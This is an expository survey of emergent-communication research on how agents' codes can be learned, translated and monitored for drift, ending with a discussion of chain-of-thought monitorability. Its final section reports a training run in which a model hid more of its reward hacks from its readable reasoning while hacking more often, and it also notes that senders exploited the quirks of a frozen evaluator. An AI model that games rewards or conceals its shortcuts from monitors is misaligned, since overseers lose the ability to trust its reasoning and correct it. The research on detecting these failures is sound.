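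### A learning curve for agents

With agents, a tester can control exposure exactly. The tester freezes a trained sender and gives a new receiver k labelled examples, each pairing a message with the item it stands for. The receiver learns from them, then stops learning and takes the test. Repeating this with fresh receivers and different values of k gives a learning curve of score against k. The score at k = 0 measures inherent intelligibility, and any rise above it measures acquired intelligibility.

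Two codes can give a receiver the same accuracy before any lessons but have very different learning curves. Suppose both codes describe the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, with two symbols per message. The structured code has one symbol for each colour and one for each shape, while the unstructured code gives each item an arbitrary pair of symbols. Before any lessons, a receiver choosing among all 16 items is right 1/16 of the time, or about 6%, with either code.

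With the unstructured code, k examples teach the receiver k messages. The other 16 − k messages must stand for the other 16 − k items, so guessing among those items gets one more right on average. The expected score is (k + 1)/16. With the structured code, suppose each example shows a new colour and a new shape, and the receiver knows that the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. By the same reasoning, it gets the colour right with probability (k + 1)/4 and the shape right with the same probability, so its expected score is ((k + 1)/4)², up to k = 3.

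| Labelled examples (k) | Structured code | Unstructured code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 56% | 19% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 8 | 100% | 56% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

These scores cover all 16 messages, including those in the lesson. After three examples, a receiver would score 100% on the 13 untaught messages with the structured code and 1/13, or 8%, with the unstructured one. Testers should report scores on untaught messages separately, because a receiver can do well on the taught ones by memorising them.

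Real networks need far more examples than this ideal learner, and they may go over the same examples many times. The tester should therefore report the amount of training as well as k. A language model can be given its examples in the prompt, which makes small values of k practical.

A curve can also start low and rise quickly. In the earlier example of three small codes, a receiver that knew code P misread every message in code R, which had swapped the symbols for circle and square. One labelled example of the swap would be enough to correct this if the receiver could infer the rest. A curve may also level off below the partner score. If a newcomer receives messages from two agents with reversed codes, as in *Successful Misunderstandings*, and cannot tell which of them is sending, no number of examples will raise its score above 50%.

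The learning curve depends on the receiver as well as the code, since a larger network or a better training method may learn any code faster. A fair comparison therefore uses the same kind of receiver for both codes. Comparing each code with a shuffled version, in which the same messages are randomly reassigned to items, shows how much the receiver gains from the code's structure.

### Codes that new agents learn easily

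Li and Bowling ran an early version of this test in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019). Their senders described each of 32 objects (eight colours in four shapes) with two symbols from a set of eight, and receivers picked the object from five candidates. To test a code, they froze the sender, trained 30 new receivers on it by reward, and recorded how quickly success rose. Receivers learned an artificial code with perfect structure much faster than shuffled versions of it.

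They then tried to get senders to develop codes that were easier to teach. In one group, each sender trained with a single receiver for 300,000 updates. In another, a new receiver replaced the old one every 6,000 updates, so each sender had 50 receivers in turn. Both groups reached a partner score of about 97%, but new receivers learned the second group's codes faster. Those codes also had slightly more structure, with an average topographic similarity of 0.59 compared with 0.51.

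Replacing receivers helped less when a sender had ten of them and the researchers replaced one at a time. Success then fell only to about 82% after each replacement, compared with 20%, the level of guessing, when the sender had a single receiver. Li and Bowling suggest that the sharp drop in reward makes the sender try other messages, which lets the code change into one that a new receiver can learn.

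"Easy to teach" is relative here. Each new receiver had up to 100,000 games (1,000 updates of 100 games) to learn the names of 32 objects, far more than a person would be willing to play.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues tested whether a newcomer of a different design could learn an existing code (*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, 2023). They added small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages to seven image-recognition networks that differed in architecture or training. Each message was a list of 16 or 64 numbers instead of symbols, and the receiver used it to pick out one photograph among 64. When all seven networks trained together, they averaged 97% to 98% accuracy across all pairings.

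For the newcomer test, the researchers trained six of the networks together, froze them and then added the seventh. With the longer messages, every newcomer reached at least 90%, whether it sent or received. Four other networks, not used in the earlier experiments, passed 95% after one round of training. This is much better than strangers usually do in cross-play, but one round covered about 45,000 photographs, so the result does not show much about what a newcomer understands after a few examples. Almost all the networks had also learned to recognise objects by training on the same photo collection, which may have made them represent images similarly enough for a code to transfer easily.

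Mahaut and colleagues found that a newcomer learned the code faster than the whole enlarged community could develop one from scratch. Part of that advantage may come from how they measured learning time. In a community of seven, each agent sees only a seventh of the photographs in each round, whereas a newcomer presumably took part in every game. Comparing the number of games each agent had played would be fairer.

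### People learning a language with a model

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, measured how much people learn from a short course. They taught 45 people an artificial language for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. The words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", were random and had no structure. Each participant studied 15 of the 27 possible pictures, going through the words twice and practising by guessing.

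After this, people guessed correctly 47.0% of the time, but only 10.4% of their answers were right when they had to write the word for a picture themselves. Because understanding a word was much easier than producing it, a test of whether people can follow agents' messages should not ask them to write in the code.

Next, participants used the language in a referential game with four candidates, taking turns as sender and receiver. Thirty played in pairs, and the other 15 played with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model, though the researchers told them their partner was a person. The model's prompt contained the vocabulary, so it did not have to remember anything.

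Pairs of people improved from 51.8% success in the first round to 79.8% in the fourth. Human–model pairs reached 66.2%. Corrected for guessing, the human–model score is (0.662 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.55, compared with 0.73 for pairs of people. The human–model pairs were still improving, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues expect they would have done better with more time.

The players soon changed the original language, so these scores do not measure how well people had learned it. People replaced most of the words and kept only pieces of them. One pair wrote "pufepufe" for two green shapes, repeating a word to show the number. The model's vocabulary changed too, because each new word it produced replaced the old one in its prompt. When two models played together, they often used one word for several pictures, so only 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. Languages from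 pairs of one person and one model were closer to the human ones, with shorter and more varied words.

A person and a model can thus work out a shared language, at least for 27 simple pictures. This doesn't show whether a person could learn a code that agents had already settled on, because then only the person would adapt. The same course would test this if the researchers replaced the random words with a frozen sender's messages and tested people after each lesson. Comparing these people with a group that learned a shuffled version of the code would show how much its structure helped them.

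### Translation as an aid

A person could use an aid instead of learning the code. The simplest is a glossary, such as the list of rules that *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* extracts from messages. Comparing people's scores with and without the list would show how much it helps. A more complex aid is a translator, which turns each message into a phrase or sentence.

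In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) translated agents' messages by comparing what a listener could infer from them with what a listener could infer from human phrases. Their method estimates which situations would lead an agent to send a given message and which would lead a person to use a given phrase. It then chooses the phrase whose likely situations best match those of the message. The method needs records of people talking while they play the same game, but no sentence-by-sentence translations.

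Choosing instead the phrase that earns the most reward can mislead the listener, as Andreas and colleagues show with an example. Suppose the sender has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's language has words only for "few" and "many" sides. The listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. The hexagon is large, and "few" is the only word that reliably makes the listener pull the right lever. Translating "hexagon" as "few" therefore earns full reward but gives the listener a false description of the shape.

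In theory, translating messages by matching beliefs loses little reward. Andreas and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D), where D measures the average difference between the beliefs that a message and its translation would give a listener. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

The translations sometimes conveyed little. In one task, two cars that could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A program that imitated a human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the sending car had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages from people. Translation therefore raised its accuracy 7 percentage points above chance, about a quarter of the 27-point gain from human messages. The translations worked much better on a simpler task with colours.

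### Translating without paired examples

Records of people playing the same game are often unavailable. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method that does not rely on such records.

1. A sender and a receiver learn a referential game with ten photographs. Each message has six symbols from a set of 64.
2. The researchers collect the messages into a corpus, without the photographs. They also collect English captions written by people for photographs of the same kind. Nothing links a message to a caption.
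3. A language model that already knows English trains on the messages, so that it can represent both languages.
4. The model learns to translate in both directions by back-translation. It turns a message into English, then learns to recover the original message from that English, and does the same starting from captions. It also practises restoring sentences in which some words are missing or out of order.

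This can work because both collections describe similar scenes. If certain symbols occur together about as often as the words for a common scene do, the model can use that similarity to match the symbols to the words.

Levy and colleagues compared each translation with the five human captions for the photograph and kept the best score. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The CLIP score comes from a separate model that rates how well a text fits a picture. The researchers varied how similar the wrong candidates were to the target:

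| Game | Wrong candidates | Agents' accuracy | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any photographs | 80.2% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | The same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Category | The same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | – | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

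The agents' success did not predict how well their codes translated. The random game had the highest accuracy but the third-highest BLEU score, and the category game had the lowest accuracy but the second-highest BLEU score. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents in the category game used fewer symbols and more predictable messages, which are easier to translate.

All the BLEU scores are low, but the same system also scored only 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions into English, with fewer captions to learn from. The CLIP scores are a clearer measure of how far the translations fall short of good descriptions. Human captions scored 0.29, which puts the translations only 18% to 29% of the way from untrained agents' messages to human captions. The differences in CLIP score between the four games are smaller than their margins of error.

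### What the translator may have added

A translator trained on captions learns what they usually contain, so it can produce a plausible caption even when the message contains very little. One translation ended with "and a mouse" although the picture showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues think the system added words to reach the usual length of a caption.

Even correct details may come from the translator rather than the message. In one published example, the translation was "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches a human caption word for word. The message was one symbol followed by a second symbol repeated five times. It may be the agents' label for exactly that scene, or it may mean something broader, such as people indoors, for which the translator supplied a typical caption. It is impossible to tell which from this example, especially since the researchers chose it from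 the translations with the highest BLEU scores.

Checking a translation means looking at all the pictures for which the sender uses the message. If only half of them show a video game, the message does not mean "video game", even if the translation looks good in one case. Levy and colleagues ran a related check on a separate game, in which each picture had a single main concept. One broad group, such as animals, covered more than half the pictures for 67% of the messages, but more than 90% of the pictures for only 23% of the messages. Most messages in that game were therefore too vague to translate confidently into a sentence that names a particular animal or object.

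The comparison with untrained agents does not rule out this problem. Their BLEU score of 0.07 shows that the system could not turn meaningless messages into good captions, but even an irrelevant caption would probably score higher, because many captions share phrases such as "a man standing on a". A stricter baseline would score each translation against the captions of a different picture, so that any score would come from what captions have in common.

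Back-translation does not guarantee the right meaning either. If the system consistently translates the symbol for zebras as "elephants" and "elephants" back to the same symbol, every message returns intact. Something like this may have happened in the Chinese test, where a caption about two zebras on grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field".

### Scoring the game with the translation

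Researchers of human languages have raised a similar objection to translation scores. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, argue that the usual scores measure how faithfully isolated sentences are translated, but not whether a conversation succeeds. Their tests include simulated users who reply to the translated messages. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) evaluates translators by their effect on a game in which language models exchange messages and issue orders. A translator connects two groups of players who use different languages. The study compares these players with others who share a language, send no messages or send random ones.

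Agent codes allow an even simpler check, because the game already has right answers. The tester gives a new reader the English translation and the original candidate pictures, then scores the reader's choice. An invented detail will not usually raise the score. If the wrong pictures are as typical as the target, a plausible caption with no information from the message will lead the reader to the target no more often than to any other picture. A false detail may lead the reader to the wrong one.

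Levy and colleagues suggest a different check, in which the original receiver judges a message that has been translated into English and back. That would reveal lost details, but it would miss zebras mistranslated as elephants, because translating back would restore the original symbol. The reader needs to work from the English and should have had no part in training the translator. Otherwise, the reader and translator could develop a private code made of English words.

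With ten candidates, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reader | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original receiver | Original message | 0.80 |
| New reader | Human caption | 0.95 |
| New reader | Translation of the message | 0.45 |
| New reader | Translation of a message about another picture | 0.10 |

The human captions show that the reader can do the task. The reader may score higher with them than the original receiver does with the code, because a caption can contain more information than the message did. The translations from other pictures give the baseline score, which here is the same as the score from guessing. The reader's gain over that baseline with the correct translations is therefore (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50, or half, of the original receiver's gain with the code.

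The tester can find out which details are reliable by removing them one at a time. If the score falls without the colour, the colour was probably in the message. If the score stays the same without "and a mouse", the phrase contributed nothing, and if it rises, the phrase was misleading. This works only if the wrong candidates differ from the right one in the detail being tested, because a reader choosing between a giraffe and a fire hydrant needs very little of the sentence.

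People are the best readers for this test if the translations are for people. A vision-language model could screen more translations first, provided it does well on the human captions. The tester would also need to repeat the check for each run. Levy and colleagues found that the pictures whose messages translated well differed from run to run, so a good result with one code is little reason to trust a translator on the next.

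## Testing whether a code stays readable as training continues

A translator or glossary fits a code as it was when the translator or glossary was made. If the agents keep learning, their code can change, and earlier test scores may no longer apply. Researchers can't detect this change from the agents' own success, because partners adapt to each other as the code changes.

Suppose a sender uses signal 3 for a red circle and never uses signal 7. While exploring, it sometimes sends 7 for a red circle, and the receiver gradually learns what 7 means. Both signals now earn the same reward, so the sender may by chance end up using only 7. It can then use signal 3 for something else, such as a blue square. The partners rarely misunderstand each other during these changes, but a listener that learned the original code will now interpret signal 3 as a red circle when the sender means a blue square.

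Some learners are less likely than others to change their code as training continues. In Barrett's urn game, the sender's urn for state A held over 300,000 balls for one signal after a million plays, so adding a few balls for another signal would hardly affect the sender's choices. Neural networks have no such tally, and continued training can overwrite what they learned earlier.

### Saving receivers along the way

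To detect a shift, a tester can save frozen copies of the receiver at set points in training. The tester also sets aside items that the agents never train on, each with a fixed list of candidates. Each later version of the sender describes these same items, and every saved receiver tries to pick them out. Graesser and colleagues used archived agents in a similar way to find which community's code had survived contact.

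An invented example has ten items and eleven signals. Between one save and the next, two items change signals in the way just described, and the current partner learns the new signals. For simplicity, we assume that a saved receiver misidentifies every item whose signal has changed since that receiver was saved.

| Updates since the first save | Current partner | Receiver from the first save | Receiver from the previous save |
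|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The partner score stays constant, while the first receiver goes from decoding every item correctly to decoding two in ten. The pair's code changes gradually from version to version. The last column shows why the tester should keep the oldest receiver. Someone who compares each version only with the one before will find the same modest loss every time and may conclude that the code is fairly stable. Retraining a translator on every new version would hide the shift completely.

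Researchers who also save the senders can test whether the current receiver understands old messages. This matters if they want to use the current agents to interpret old logs.

If the partner score falls along with the saved receiver's score, the sender may simply have become worse at the task. If only the saved receiver's score falls, the code has changed, but people may still be able to read it. A network can fail on messages that differ only slightly from those it trained on, such as when the sender starts repeating the last symbol. The tester therefore also needs human readers for codes that people can partly read.

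Each round of testing should use new people, since anyone who took part in an earlier round may have learned some of the code. But scores also vary from person to person. When Carmeli and colleagues tested 15 people on invented words for flags, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.18. With that much variation, the average scores of two panels of that size would have to differ by about 0.13 before the tester could be reasonably sure that the code had changed. It would help to give every panel some messages from the first sender as well. If scores on those old messages also drop, the new panel is probably less skilled or less careful than the last one.

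### Agents that start from English

A shift is easier to see in agents that start with a human language, because the original meanings of their words are known. Researchers call this kind of shift language drift. The studies described here date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks that were tiny by current standards.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game between two agents that have already learned to translate from human examples. The sender translates a French photo caption into English, and the receiver, which sees only the English, translates it into German. During the game, the receiver learns from the correct German caption. The sender's reward depends on the probability the receiver assigns to that caption, regardless of whether the English is good English.

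The researchers used BLEU to measure how closely both translations matched human ones. They also tried giving the sender two more rewards, one based on a language model's rating of how plausible the message was as English and the other on a program's rating of how well the message fitted the photograph. The language model used for the results below was trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training in the game | German | English |
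|---|---|---|
| None | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Plus photograph reward | 26.23 | 14.20 |
| Plus plausible-English reward | 26.88 | 21.63 |
| Plus both rewards | 27.87 | 23.65 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. One sender came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words. For a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and its partner produced a perfect German sentence about a child on a rock.

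Most of the improvement did not require drift, since training only the receiver produced about three quarters of it (6.07 of 8.21 points) and left the English unchanged. Adding the two rewards also improved the German beyond what the task reward achieved alone, so readable English was not a handicap in this game. When only the reward for plausible English was added, the English could still omit content. For example, "a man in a black jacket" became "a man in a jacket", and the colour returned only when the reward also depended on the photograph.

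BLEU measures distance from a human translation, so it can't show whether people would still understand the English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested this with people. A sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a receiver had to choose the right one. One receiver was the sender's partner, which learned together with it, and another was a frozen receiver that had trained only on human captions. The researchers also collected 400 human answers for each sender. Each session mixed messages from several senders so that people could not get used to one sender's habits.

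| How the sender learned | Partner | Frozen receiver | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for departing from the original English | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward at the same time | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reward only for choosing among ready-made captions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
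| Reward only, no English | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |

On a test where guessing would score 0.50, training with reward after caption training raised the partner score by 5 points and lowered people's score by 16. The most successful pair used a code that people could not read at all.

The frozen receiver's scores were much closer to people's than the partner's were. Across the nine senders that generated their own English, the frozen receiver's score was always within 0.08 of people's, while the partner's was up to 0.23 too high. This is good evidence for using saved receivers, at least if they first learned from human language. A tester could run one often and recruit people only when its score falls.

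The frozen receiver became a less reliable stand-in for people when the researchers used it to reward senders. Of four senders they retrained this way, three then did noticeably better with it than with people, and one of these scored 0.80 with the receiver and 0.68 with people. Two of the three had scored the same with both before retraining. The senders evidently learned to exploit quirks of the frozen receiver that people don't share, so the receiver used for testing should not be used in training.

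The remedy that worked best was to stop reward from changing how sentences were written. A frozen caption model proposed 20 sentences, and the sender learned from reward only which one to send. But even correct English can acquire private meanings. In another experiment, the sender could choose only among captions that people had written for the target. Once it sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the partner chose correctly, presumably because the two agents had learned to associate the sentence with some other difference between such pictures. As the researchers let more parts of the agents learn, the partner's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96 and people's score fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The fall is small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, checking the sentences for grammar and truth would not reveal it, because they were all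 correct.

### Remedies that have to continue

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game and tried to prevent drift without adding a reward for good English. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current agents, called the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a short time, during which their English may begin to drift.
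3. Have the teacher sender translate many captions, and train the student sender briefly to imitate it.
4. Let the student receiver adapt to the student sender, and start again.

The idea is that a student with little time to learn will learn the regular patterns in the teacher's language and miss its oddities. After most of the imitation phases, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

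With ordinary training, the German improved by 11.3 BLEU points and the English worsened by 10.2. With the cycle, the German improved by 12.6 points and the English kept its original score. Lu and colleagues also had a fixed program choose which of 20 photographs matched the English. This amounts to a functional test with a saved reader. The program's accuracy fell during ordinary training and held steady with the cycle.

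They then stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, the English immediately began to deteriorate while the German kept improving. A sender that had passed a readability test at step 60,000 would have failed one soon afterwards, and the task score would not have shown the decline.

An older remedy has agents practise on human examples throughout training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, heavy practice preserved the English slightly better than the cycle did, but lowered the German score by 3.6 points. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that this remedy can collapse late in training. They also found that agents trained with the cycle became worse at predicting human text, and proposed combining the two methods. The risk of late collapse is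 another reason to keep testing after early results look good.

### Reasoning that has no receiver

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train this reasoning largely by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, so the reward again doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the text. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as an open question which kinds of training pressure make written reasoning harder to monitor.

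Unlike a message to a partner, a model's reasoning only has to be useful to the model itself, which uses the earlier text as it writes the rest. There is therefore no partner score, and the closest substitute is how often the model solves the problem. The rest of the test stays the same, with a fixed set of problems, a frozen reader and a new human panel for each version of the model. But the tester has to invent a task for the reader, since reasoning comes without candidates to choose from.

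Messages between language models have a receiver, so the full test applies to them. The tester can freeze a copy of the receiving model and give it messages from later versions of the sender. This makes sense only if the code persists, which it did not in the vision-language models that invented new words for every set of flags.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. Their instructions to the rater include examples about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

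| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in English | 4 | 4 |
| Complete, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on hard problems in science, mathematics and other fields. The researchers rated only reasoning that led to correct answers. Average legibility was between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score, and average coverage was between 95.3% and 99.4%. This suggests that the reasoning of leading models was still easy to read in 2025, after a good deal of reinforcement learning.

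However, the reader was a model estimating what a person would understand, so its ratings are second-hand judgments of intelligibility. The researchers checked it on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, for instance by encoding the text or removing steps, and the ratings fell as they should. This shows that the model can detect gross damage, but not that people would follow everything it rates highly. A capable model may well fill in steps that a person would miss.

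The choice of rater also affects the scores. Qwen3 235B's legibility score dropped from 97.3% to 93.6% when the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same reasoning. A developer who switches to a newer rater between two versions of a model could mistake a difference of this size for a change in readability. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the ratings as a training target, for much the same reason that a saved receiver should not be used to give rewards.

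### When the set-up garbles the text

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported the less reassuring result that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote nonsense while working on graduate-level science questions. The reader was again a model, GPT-4o, which gave the reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.3 (higher is less legible).

The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the server running the model had caused the illegibility. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, three times each, using another company's server. Average illegibility fell to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas about a fifth had scored 7 or more in the original data. The model also got fewer answers wrong, 29% instead of 40%. The original author replied that this was convincing evidence that faulty set-ups had contaminated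 the results.

The nonsense therefore seems to have come mostly from a badly configured server rather than from what the model had learned. In a repeated test, the same fault could make one version of a model look much less readable than the last. Testers should run all versions on the same set-up and check the answers as well as the reasoning. If a model's accuracy and readability fall together, the set-up may well be the cause.

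### Letting a weaker model finish the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's reasoning by giving it the beginning and having it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the weaker model's accuracy across them. Their data covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, on competition mathematics, science questions and law-school logic puzzles. The weaker models were mainly Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, both small, and no people took part.

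A reader might succeed by copying an answer that already appears in the text. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only beginnings that did not contain the answer, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar (an average correlation of 0.84). Rankings from the two small readers also agreed closely, at about 0.90.

More accurate models tended to be less helpful to the weak readers, with a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its readers' accuracy. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and the rank correlation across the 12 models' averages is only about −0.17. The study is therefore weak evidence that skill reduces readability. It also compares different models, which differ in much more than how long they trained.

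The method would work well as a repeated test. A developer could give the same frozen small model each new version's reasoning on the same problems. If new versions still solved the problems but their reasoning helped the small model less and less, the cause might be unfamiliar wording or skipped steps. The coverage ratings from Emmons and colleagues could help tell which.

### Reasoning that stays readable and leaves things out

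Reasoning can also become less informative while every sentence remains clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a case from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and Google examined how this affected the model's mentions of reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended.

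Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though the comparison includes only two runs.

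Suppose the model had hacked 100 times at the start, and that the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of them. It would have hacked 126 times at the end. The hacks mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning, and understood every word, would have concluded that hacking had become slightly less common.

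Neither a saved reader nor a new human panel would have noticed anything wrong, because questions about a text can only cover what is in it. A coverage rating might catch some omissions, but not if the model wrote a complete and plausible solution that differed from what it had done. Google could count the silent hacks because it had the solutions to compare with the reasoning.
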